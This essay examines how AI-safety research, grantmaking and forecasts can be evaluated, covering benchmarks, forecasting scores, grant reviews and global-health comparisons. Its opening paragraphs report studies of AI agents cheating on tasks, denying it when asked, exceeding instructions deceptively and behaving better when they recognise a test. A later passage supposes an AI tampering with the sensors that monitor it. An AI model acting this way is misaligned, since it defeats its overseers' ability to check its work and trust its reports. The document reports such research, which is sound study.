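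OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The figures support the assumption, since even the model that cheated least did so occasionally. They also suggest that companies can greatly reduce cheating, because the rates would probably not vary so much between models if companies had no influence over them.

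Models also cheat outside Gray Swan's scenarios. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the UK AI Security Institute's study of hacking tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The institute treats its figures as minimum estimates because its automated monitor may miss some cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both exceeded their instructions and used some deception.

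It is less clear what cheating on ordinary tasks implies about catastrophes. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) takes its title from the view that small offences predict large ones. This view has some support from an August 2026 Anthropic study, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a low cheating rate is only weak reassurance, because models may behave better when they recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

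### Putting a score on research taste

If critics are right that taste decides what safety researchers work on, it would help to know how good that taste is. Researchers can measure this where experiments have clear results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, wrote eight AI research tasks on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. To test how well people and models choose experiments without also testing their programming, they had each participant only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI system did the coding for everyone.

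Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks, at least two for each, and the best human attempt served as the standard. Every participant could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. If the best expert took 20 hours to reach a result and a model took 10, the model scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on average (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so on average it needed less than half the best expert's computing time.

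In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested research taste without feedback. On four tasks, they hid the scoring rule and the data that participants normally used to check their progress. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The models tried to make their own tests, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Still, the result fits the critics' view that even a capable researcher makes worse choices without a reliable measure of progress.

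These are mostly skills for working on a problem someone else has chosen. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that they deliberately made their tasks easy to score and didn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. The dispute about AI risk work is largely about picking problems.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to measure judgement of AI safety proposals. There were no results to check these judgements against, so they had to use the opinions of experienced safety researchers as the answer key. The researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored the proposals again. Before the discussion, they agreed about which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers felt strongly about after the discussion. It reached 77% on the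 final set of 92 proposal pairs, which included only proposals with clearly different scores.

The low initial agreement counts against the view that safety researchers all have the same taste, and it is a good reason for funders not to rely on one or two reviewers. But researchers who disagree about individual proposals can still share a mistaken assumption about what kind of proposal is worth writing. The rise in agreement doesn't prove that their judgement improved. Some had misread a proposal and corrected the mistake, but others may have given way to a more persuasive colleague. Without results, Baig and colleagues can't measure how much of each happened.

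### The objection that tests reward easy problems

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, claimed that most AI safety researchers were searching under the streetlight, meaning that they worked on easy problems instead of the ones that mattered. Defenders of AI risk work often make this complaint about donors who insist on measurable results, but Wentworth made it about the field itself. He took the claim as given and tried to explain how the field had ended up this way.

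His explanation begins with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is so hard, realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge decide who is right. He soon has some small but tangible results. He feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep funding him.

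Alice might also have persisted until she burned out or her funders noticed that she had produced nothing. In each case the hard problem loses a researcher, while Bob keeps working on the easy one. It is difficult to measure how much Bob's work helps humanity survive, but easy to see that he has produced something. When this happens across a whole field, the field fills with people working on easy problems. Wentworth acknowledged that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, since the same thing would happen whether or not they were valuable.

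The effect can be very strong. Suppose that 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. Each year, 20% of the first group and 80% of the second have enough to show for their work to carry on. After three years the numbers are

hard problem: 100 × 0.2³ ≈ 1

easy problem: 100 × 0.8³ ≈ 51

Nobody in this example has decided that the easy problem matters more, but a newcomer who sees 51 people working on it and one on the other problem might easily think that someone has.

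Wentworth thought AI companies select ideas in a similar way. He imagined a company head who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. One respected thinker says safety is incompatible with racing, while another's views leave some room for racing. The company adopts the second thinker's views in an even more convenient version.

He also thought that individuals turn away from hard problems before anyone selects them. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, studies the same problem as Alice and sees that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, in an extreme case leaving them with no warning that anything was wrong. She wonders whether the problem could be solved without trustworthy sensors, can't see where to begin, and switches to something easier. Afterwards she finds a reason for the change, or her friends treat her new work as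 useful and she never asks whether it is.

Carol's problem makes it hard to judge research by tests, because if an AI system can interfere with the measurements, test results are least informative in the worst cases. Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist, who he thought could find ways to approach such problems, and to give them a community mostly separate from the existing field. That might protect them from the field's habits, but it wouldn't give them outcome feedback, so they could develop shared errors of their own.

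#### Choosing by tractability

Later reviewers of Wentworth's post disagreed about how much it explained. One wrote that much of what he called streetlighting was "correct prioritization by tractability", meaning that people sensibly chose problems they could make progress on. This reviewer also thought Wentworth was wrong about some checkable facts, including the technical background of people on a well-known training programme, and cited a commenter's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. Another reviewer found Wentworth's account of streetlighting and flinching insightful, but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity without trying to solve the whole problem.

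A simple example shows when the reply about tractability succeeds. Suppose that solving a hard problem would be worth 100 units and one more researcher has a 0.1% chance of making the difference. Solving an easy problem would be worth 1 unit, and the researcher has a 30% chance:

hard: 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 units

easy: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 units

The easy problem is the better choice. But if its solution is worth only 0.1 units, the expected value falls to 0.03 and the hard problem becomes the better choice. Bob's results are good evidence for the 30% but no evidence of whether a solution is worth 1 unit or 0.1, so neither Wentworth nor his critics can settle the matter by pointing to what the field has produced.

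People had the same argument about Google DeepMind's change of direction in interpretability. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* felt that most of the field had given up on solving misalignment and was pursuing more convenient goals. The commenter added that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their discoveries around practical benefits within ten years. Another replied that the "vast, vast majority" of progress in the world comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that researchers who pursue both understanding and a measurable score will end up pursuing only the score.

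Google DeepMind's two-week limit could push someone like Alice out. The team answers that she should spend two weeks on one approach and, if it fails, try another approach to the same problem. It agrees that some of the field should do open-ended science, but thinks too many people already want to, because they enjoy it. Google DeepMind thinks researchers left to themselves tend to choose beautiful questions with no clear use, whereas Wentworth thinks they tend to choose easy ones with quick results, and both could be right about different people.

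Funders can reduce the selection effect without giving up on tests. Alice learned why a hard problem was hard, and a funder could count a clear explanation of that as a result. The funder would again need expert opinion to judge whether her explanation was correct, but she wouldn't have to leave the field for being honest about her progress.

### Scores that rise without safety work

Scores on even a good safety benchmark may improve for reasons unrelated to safety research. To investigate this, Ren and colleagues in *Safetywashing* (2024) combined each of many language models' results on standard ability tests into a single capability score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results that accounts for the most variation between models. They then calculated how closely the scores on each safety benchmark followed the capability scores.

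Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability, including scores on popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge. Scores on some other tests had little relation to capability, such as one measure of whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models were less safe. The researchers used the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

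A safety benchmark can be useful even if it correlates closely with general capability, because a model that tells fewer falsehoods may be safer whatever the cause. But the correlation means that part of any improvement in the score might have happened without safety work. If a score rises by 15 points in a year and improvements in general capability would have raised it by 12 anyway, a safety programme can take credit for at most 3 of the 15 points.

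The models in that study are now very old, but newer results allow some comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn found that TasteVal scores track a general index of AI capability very closely, so this kind of research taste seems to improve as models improve. In *TASTE*, however, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged safety proposals only about as well as chance, despite being among the best models on general tests. If that holds up, better general ability doesn't automatically bring better judgement of safety research. But the test used only 92 pairs of proposals, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

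Gray Swan's cheating figures are harder to interpret. Faisal notes that the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. These seven may cheat less because of better safety training, or because they can do the tasks without cheating. Comparing cheating rates with capability across all 20 models, especially among models from the same company, would help separate these explanations.

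### From present models to a catastrophe

These tests mostly improve the evidence about outputs and intermediate effects in the chain from money to the final outcome. Planted answers can show that an auditing method works on certain models, and cheating rates can show whether current agents behave better than earlier ones. People can sometimes observe adoption too. For example, Anthropic has used its auditing agents to examine new models. But a company can release a model despite the warnings of an excellent audit, and none of these tests measures how often a warning changes the decision.

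The tests also cover only part of AI risk work. Nobody can plant a known answer in a campaign for new laws or in a fellowship that helps people change careers. A grantmaker choosing between those and an auditing project would have much better evidence about the auditing project, and might favour it for that reason alone, which could skew a whole budget towards work that is easier to test.

The largest gap is between good results on current models and a lower chance of catastrophe from later ones. Each time a company releases a more capable model, researchers can examine a small part of this gap by checking whether methods developed on older models still work, as Anthropic did with its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If researchers wrote down predictions before each release and kept a long record of what failed and how they fixed it, they could see how quickly safety methods go out of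 date. Such a record would be less informative about a model that could recognise every test.

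## Proposals to score forecasts and review grants afterwards

Funders and strategists could also keep a record of their predictions, since judgement is most of what they produce. People can score forecasts, review old grants, fund projects only after they have succeeded, or publish the calculations behind a donation so that others can check them. Reviewers from the same community may share its mistakes, so the choice of reviewer matters.

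### Scoring forecasts

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that two groups had put on this outcome in 2022. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave it 2.3%, and experts in the subject gave it 8.6%. Their scores are

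superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Both scores are terrible, though the experts' is slightly better. One bad score proves little, because even a well-calibrated forecaster who gives events a 2.3% chance should expect about one in 43 of them to happen. It takes many forecasts to separate skill from luck.

The score also rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is q and someone forecasts p, the score they should expect is

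q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q, so a forecaster who exaggerates or hedges does worse on average.

In 2022 Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy scored more than 700 predictions that its staff had made about their grants and that had come due. The probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that things the staff called 70% likely happened roughly 70% of the time. But the average Brier score was about 0.22, not much better than answering 50% to everything. The predictions were about what grantees would do, so even a perfect score would not show whether the grants had reduced any risk.

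#### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to link forecasting skill to views about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to predict accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

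Longterm Wiki puts the median expert's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster's at 0.38%, about eight times lower. Months of structured debate barely narrowed the gap.

Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle it either, since survival would favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03 to 1. The organisers hoped the shorter-range questions would help sooner, by showing which people to trust.

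By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, covering AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse.

The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about the long-term risks were all close to zero, so a donor can't use accuracy scores to decide whether to believe the 3% or the 0.38% estimate. The result also counts against the claims that people who worry about extinction are simply bad forecasters and that people who don't worry haven't been paying attention.

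The AI questions might look like an exception. On four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts did so by less. That might seem like a reason to give more weight to their view of extinction too.

The climate questions are a good reason for caution, because experts there also expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did, and they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Experts may generally expect more progress in their own fields, which would have made them more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Four questions about AI benchmarks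 aren't independent either, since one general burst of progress could settle all of them. A forecaster can also be right that AI will improve quickly but wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

#### From months to decades

Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These methods did well because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. But a catastrophe is a break in the trend, and skill at predicting ordinary years may not help forecasters predict one.

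For rare disasters a good record can even point the wrong way. Imagine a disaster with a true chance of 1% a year. One forecaster says 1% every year for 30 years, and another says 0%. The chance that the disaster never comes in that time is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

In that case the second forecaster gets a perfect Brier score and the first doesn't. The forecaster who was wrong therefore gets the better score about three times out of four.

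Forecasters also improve by learning how accurate their forecasts were. They can get this feedback hundreds of times on questions that resolve in months, but hardly at all on questions that resolve in 30 years. The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, which will at least show whether forecasters who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight.

Scored forecasts are attractive because they are checked against events, whatever the forecaster's friends think. Superforecasters also earned their status on questions that had little to do with AI safety. But a question can still be worded so that its answer depends on an insider's opinion. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* helped change Karnofsky's mind, is one of the field's most influential thinkers, and one question due in 2030 is whether he affirms that artificial general intelligence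 exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

Questions that nobody can check in time have a similar problem. In 2021, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, and colleagues proposed rewarding people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters would say. This gives participants a reason to think hard and may well produce better estimates. But it scores them against other people's opinions, so it doesn't penalize mistakes that both groups share.

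#### Forecasting by machine

Forecasts used to be expensive because good forecasters are scarce. AI systems have nearly removed that constraint. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result on its own benchmark in 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

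A funder could now ask AI models for forecasts on every grant it considers, such as whether the team will publish a working tool within a year and whether any AI company will use it. Once enough of these questions had resolved, the funder would know how far to trust the forecasts and which of its staff forecast better than the models.

Picking a strong team of bots requires resolved questions, though. A team of all 274 Metaculus bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. The strong team consisted of the ten best bots, which Metaculus could identify because it had scored them. A funder can't pick bots this way for a forecast about 2100. Bots also aren't fully independent judges of AI risk work, because many were probably trained on the same essays that shaped the views of the people they would be checking.

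### Looking back at old grants

Retrospective evaluation means comparing a grant's results, some years later, with what people expected of it. The Long-Term Future Fund is a natural candidate because a small committee uses donors' money to make many modest grants, often to individuals with speculative projects. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) describes a round in which the committee chose 21 grantees through a mixture of independent voting and group discussion.

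Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed that round and the one before it, at least two years after the fund paid the grants. The review was deliberately quick. Sempere worked mostly alone, searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, and judged whether the project had met expectations.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
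| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. Sempere summarized the success rate as 30 to 40%, which is closer to those grants' share of the funding (41%). The six grants with little information matter more than this discrepancy, because they received over a third of the funding. If they all succeeded, the share of successful grants would rise to 74%. Sempere had at first assumed that a lack of information meant failure, but some grantees turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

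Two of the verdicts show what "successful" meant. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Sempere also wrote that the important question, whether watching the videos produces researchers, donors or some wider change, was still uncertain. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000. Its organiser reported that the money had kept it open until it could cover its own costs, and Sempere, who doesn't speak Russian, judged the grant as successful as expected. The case for the centre's impact looked much the same as it had three years before.

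Both reviews measured output and adoption, which is still useful. A fund that finds it doesn't know what became of six grants has learned about a gap in its records. Sempere also found that people who had already done similar work did noticeably better, which a committee can act on. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done such a review.

The review couldn't show whether the committee chooses well. Sempere found the success rate disappointing but noted that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. Both reactions are reasonable, so the success rate alone can't count against the fund. An admirer could attribute an 80% rate to the committee's good judgement and still praise a 20% rate as a sign of courage. If the committee wrote down a probability of success for each grant in advance, a 20% success rate that matched its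 forecasts would be some evidence that it can judge a grant's chances.

Sempere reviewed the grants as an insider, published the review for people in effective altruism, and skipped five grants because of a perceived conflict of interest. Sempere also kept most of the individual verdicts private, worrying that some were wrong and that public criticism would hurt people who had taken reasonable risks. Those are decent reasons, but keeping the verdicts private meant that nobody outside a small circle could check the work.

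Insiders have an advantage because they know which unpublished results are important. In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) looked for new managers with strong backgrounds in AI safety so that it could evaluate grants in that field more carefully. It appointed a doctoral student working on technical AI safety and a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. They probably understood the applications much better than a randomly chosen scientist would, but they were also likely to have read the same arguments as the applicants.

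Training programmes face the same difficulty. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, surveyed its alumni in 2024, and nearly 80% of respondents were working on AI safety. This is a good sign that the programme leads to jobs, but alumni who had left the field may have been less likely to reply, and many of those working in it might have entered it without the programme.

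### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which Hoffman criticised, is the obvious example of a single grant with enormous stakes and a long public record. Open Philanthropy committed the money in 2017, at $10 million a year for three years. In its published explanation, it put more weight on a partnership with OpenAI than on the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance, and the case for the grant depended on the influence this would bring.

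The same explanation disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The Amodeis and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) attributes the split to disagreements over AI safety. Also in 2021, Karnofsky left OpenAI's board and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and set off a race among technology companies. In November 2023 the board, including Toner, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Altman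 returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

Someone evaluating the grant in 2023 could therefore see far more about it than Sempere could about most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees. The extra information doesn't help much, because almost every event has two plausible interpretations.

| What happened | Reading in the grant's favour | Reading against it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grew into a leading AI company | The board seat turned out to be at one of the places that mattered most | The money and the endorsement helped to start a race |
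| Senior staff left to found Anthropic | The field gained a rival that puts more weight on safety | The field gained another competitor in the race |
| The board dismissed Altman | People concerned about safety had real power to act | They lost that power within days of using it |

The defenders' claim that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere is also hard to check. OpenAI said in 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, far below the $1 billion in pledges its backers announced in 2015. On those figures, Open Philanthropy's $30 million was roughly a fifth of the total, so it may have mattered more than the defenders suppose.

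The board crisis is the most informative event for judging the grant against its stated purpose. Open Philanthropy wanted influence over governance, and the crisis showed that staff and investors could overrule the board on its most important decision. That seems like fairly strong evidence that a board seat was worth less than it appeared in 2017. The seat could still have been worth something, since board members may have changed smaller decisions that outsiders never heard about.

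Open Philanthropy's staff could have made the OpenAI grant easier to judge by making a few numerical forecasts in 2017. For example, they could have estimated the chance that the nonprofit board would still control OpenAI in six years, and the chance that the board's decision would last if it dismissed the chief executive. Scoring those forecasts would show whether the people who made the grant understood what they were buying.

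An impartial judge is harder to find for this grant than for most. The grantmaker sat on the grantee's board, and two of the grantee's researchers advised the grantmaker. Many people who know enough to assess the grant have since worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Open Philanthropy, or have argued publicly about all three.

### Paying for results

Some people propose judging projects after they are finished and basing payment on that judgment. Someone who completes a project could sell an impact certificate, which represents the credit for the project's good effects. Under retroactive funding, a donor promises to reward projects that turn out well, and investors can pay the early costs in return for a share of the reward.

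The appeal is that somebody loses money by being wrong. If a donor will pay $200,000 for a successful project, and an investor thinks the project has a 30% chance, the investor should pay at most

0.3 × $200,000 = $60,000

for the whole of the future reward. Investors who keep overrating their friends' projects will run out of money. Grantmakers who do so may never notice.

Two trials have shown that people can run such a scheme. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace bought certificates for finished projects in 2015. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander and the funding platform Manifund tried a version with investors to fund forecasting projects. Both trials were too small to show whether the method picks better projects than ordinary grants do.

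The large trials come from software. The Optimism Collective, which runs a network for cryptocurrency transactions, has paid retroactive rewards to people who built useful things for it. In the round that ended in January 2024, it gave 30 million of its own tokens to 501 projects. More than a hundred community members voted on the awards and struggled to assess hundreds of applications each. In the next round, the voters chose which usage statistics would determine the awards.

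That change makes sense if a tool's value shows up in how much people use it. For AI safety tools, it would pay for adoption, so a widely used tool would earn a large reward even if it had failed unnoticed. The alternative is to let experts decide what succeeded, but then investors are betting on the experts' opinion. An investor who knew that a project was useless but expected the community to admire it would still have reason to buy.

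Retroactive funding also handles harm badly, as Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in 2022. Take a project with a 30% chance of doing $200,000 of good, a 20% chance of doing $1 million of harm and a 50% chance of doing nothing. On average it is worth

0.3 × $200,000 − 0.2 × $1,000,000 = −$140,000

Nobody should fund the project, but an investor would still pay up to $60,000 for its certificate, because the certificate's value can't fall below zero and the investor doesn't have to pay for any harm. Buyers can refuse to reward projects that looked reckless at the start, which helps if they can agree on which ones did. Shielding investors from the cost of harm is a serious defect in a field where Karnofsky thinks the odds of helping are barely better than even.

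### Publishing the arithmetic

A less demanding proposal is for people to write down exactly why they think a donation is worth making. In *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a commenter who takes a grantmaker's view cited Eric Neyman's estimate of the value of donating to a candidate for Congress as an example they wanted more people to follow. The piece ends by promising a later post on measuring one's own impact.

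The candidate was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill requiring the largest AI developers to follow safety plans and report serious incidents. Bores announced his campaign in October 2025. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, gave him a 20% chance of winning and tried to work out what a donation would do.

#### From dollars to votes

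The first half of the calculation runs from money to votes. Neyman put the chance that Bores would lose the Democratic primary by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%, and the cost of winning one more vote through advertising at $300. Buying 1,000 votes would therefore cost $300,000 and raise the chance of victory by 1.6 percentage points:

$300,000 ÷ 1.6 ≈ $188,000 per percentage point

Neyman thought money given on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, because a strong start attracts endorsements. A 10% discount covered the possibility that donations would provoke opponents into spending more:

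$188,000 ÷ 2.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $83,000

Neyman rounded this to $85,000, with a 50% chance that the true figure lay between $40,000 and $170,000.

The inputs were public, so Michael Dickens could check them. He rebuilt the model in *Epistemic spot check* and thought its structure was very reasonable. Giving most of the inputs a range of values widened the interval to between $36,000 and $380,000. The cost of a vote was by far the largest source of uncertainty, and Dickens thought another five to ten hours of research could narrow it.

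#### From a seat in Congress to the risk

The second half runs from a victory to the chance of a catastrophe. Neyman multiplied four numbers. Wise decisions by the US government, compared with unwise ones, would change existential risk by 5 percentage points. Congress accounts for about 10% of what the government does that matters here. Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. And half of his impact would come through other routes, such as a cabinet post, which doubles the total:

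0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

At $85,000 per percentage point, an $85,000 donation would cut the risk by about 1 in 500,000. A reader of Neyman's post calculated that this was $4 million to $5 million for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk reduction, and had seen $100 million described as a good bet for the same reduction. The reader also said that public calculations this thorough are extremely rare for existential risk.

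None of the four numbers came from an election result or a study. If each could be three times too high or three times too low, the answer could lie anywhere between 1 in 62 and 1 in 405,000. Dickens stopped checking before this half, noting that the cost of preventing extinction is what donors really care about and is much harder to estimate. Even so, a reader who thinks 2% is absurd can substitute another number and recalculate, which isn't possible with a grantmaker's general impression.

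In a short post that December, Neyman rated donations to Bores as about 25 times better than donations to standard AI safety charities like the Long-Term Future Fund. Both sides of the comparison depend heavily on judgement, given the limits of what Sempere could find out about that fund's grants.

#### The vote

Two months before the primary, Neyman published revised numbers in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026). Bores's chance had risen to 30%, but a donation now did less. A gift of $3,500 would raise his chance by a little over 0.01 percentage points, which works out at over $300,000 per point. Part of the change was expected, because the early bonus had gone. The race had stayed close, which made each vote more valuable. But Bores and outside groups had more money than Neyman had foreseen, so each extra dollar won fewer votes, and a vote now cost about $700.

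On 23 June 2026 Bores lost to Micah Lasher. The Information reported a margin of about 5,000 votes. Political groups that favour AI regulation had spent $19 million to support Bores, according to Rogelberg, and a group tied to OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent $8 million against him.

The result gives Neyman a score. The final forecast was 55% for Lasher, 30% for Bores and 15% for the third main candidate, Jack Schlossberg, while prediction markets had them at 45%, 30% and 25%. Adding up the squared errors for all three gives

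Neyman: 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.15² ≈ 0.32

markets: 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.25² ≈ 0.46

Lower scores are better, so Neyman beat the markets, though on only one race. Losing a bet that had a 30% chance of winning doesn't show that the bet was bad. At $700 a vote, closing the gap of 5,000 votes would have taken about 1,000 more donors giving $3,500 each, so no single donor's decision changed the outcome.

The effect on AI risk is still unclear, including whether it was good or bad. Neyman had warned that opponents wanted to make an example of Bores so that other politicians would avoid the subject. If so, his defeat after such heavy spending may have done some damage. But Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda. If he does, the two candidates differed less than donors thought, and a Bores victory would have been less valuable than they thought.

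The voters of Manhattan were outside judges, unlike most people who assess AI risk work. But they were choosing a representative, and Rogelberg cites a survey in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters. The people who judged the donation itself mostly knew one another's work. In *Coming around to political donations*, one donor recalls reading Neyman's analysis, talking to friends and speaking briefly with Bores. That is more checking than most donors do, though much of it was within one circle.

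If Lasher wins the seat, anyone can compare the AI bills he sponsors and his votes with what Bores had promised to do. That comparison could provide some of the missing evidence about Neyman's 2%.

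## How far global health work is corrected by results

Critics contrast AI risk work with global health, where trials and outcome data are supposed to show donors their mistakes. This sometimes happens, but GiveWell, whose recommendations many effective altruists follow, did not start formally reviewing its past grants until 2025. One of its first two reviews suggested that its original estimate had been about five times too high.

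### A top charity that failed its trial

The clearest case of correction is No Lean Season, which offered small interest-free loans to poor farm workers in northern Bangladesh. Work there is scarce in the months before the main harvest, and the loan paid for a bus ticket to somewhere with jobs. VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017) describes the original trial, which began in 2008 with 1,900 households. Loans or grants worth about $9 raised the share of households that sent someone away to work from 36% to 58%, and people in those households ate at least 550 more calories a day.

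A 2014 trial also found more migration. A 2013 trial found no increase, possibly because of political violence that year. GiveWell weighed all three trials and named No Lean Season a top charity in November 2017, estimating that it did about five times as much good per dollar as giving people cash.

By then a much larger test had begun. According to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status*, the programme offered loans to 158,155 households in 2017, up from 16,268 the year before. *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers randomly chose which branches of the local partner organisation would run the programme, then compared villages that got loans with villages under branches that didn't run it. They also surveyed villages without loans at different distances from the programme, in case migrants from one village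 were taking jobs from people in another.

The survey covered about 4,500 households. Those in villages with loans were only 0.9 percentage points more likely to send a migrant, with a standard error of 3.6 points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

0.9 ± 1.96 × 3.6 ≈ −6 to +8 percentage points

The 22-point rise from the first trial is far outside that range. Bryan and colleagues also found no evidence of an effect on income, calories or spending on food.

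GiveWell had been assuming that No Lean Season would cause 80% as much extra migration as the most successful version in the 2014 trial. It cut this to 40%, which halved its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness, and took the programme off the list after about a year. GiveWell kept the figure above zero because it still gave the earlier trials some weight, though how much to give them was a guess.

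Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023), in *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, attribute much of the programme's failure to how loan officers chose whom to approach. A loan does little for someone who would have migrated anyway, but nobody can tell by looking at a migrant whether the loan made the difference. The partner judged its officers by how many loans they made, so their safest choice was to approach people who already planned to leave. The programme would have looked successful to anyone counting loans or borrowers who migrated, and its failure stayed hidden until researchers compared the villages.

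A second large trial in 2018 was more encouraging in the original districts, where migration rose by 12 points, but found no effect in the new ones. Evidence Action, the charity in charge, decided to close the programme before it had those results. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* explains that the charity had broken with its local partner in early 2019, after allegations about improper government licences and a request for a bribe, and that the 2017 results made finding a new partner seem not worthwhile. The 2017 trial had led to No Lean Season losing its recommendation, but the programme closed only after the allegations as well. Evidence Action's *Exited Programs* still says it is unclear whether such loans are a cost-effective answer to seasonal poverty.

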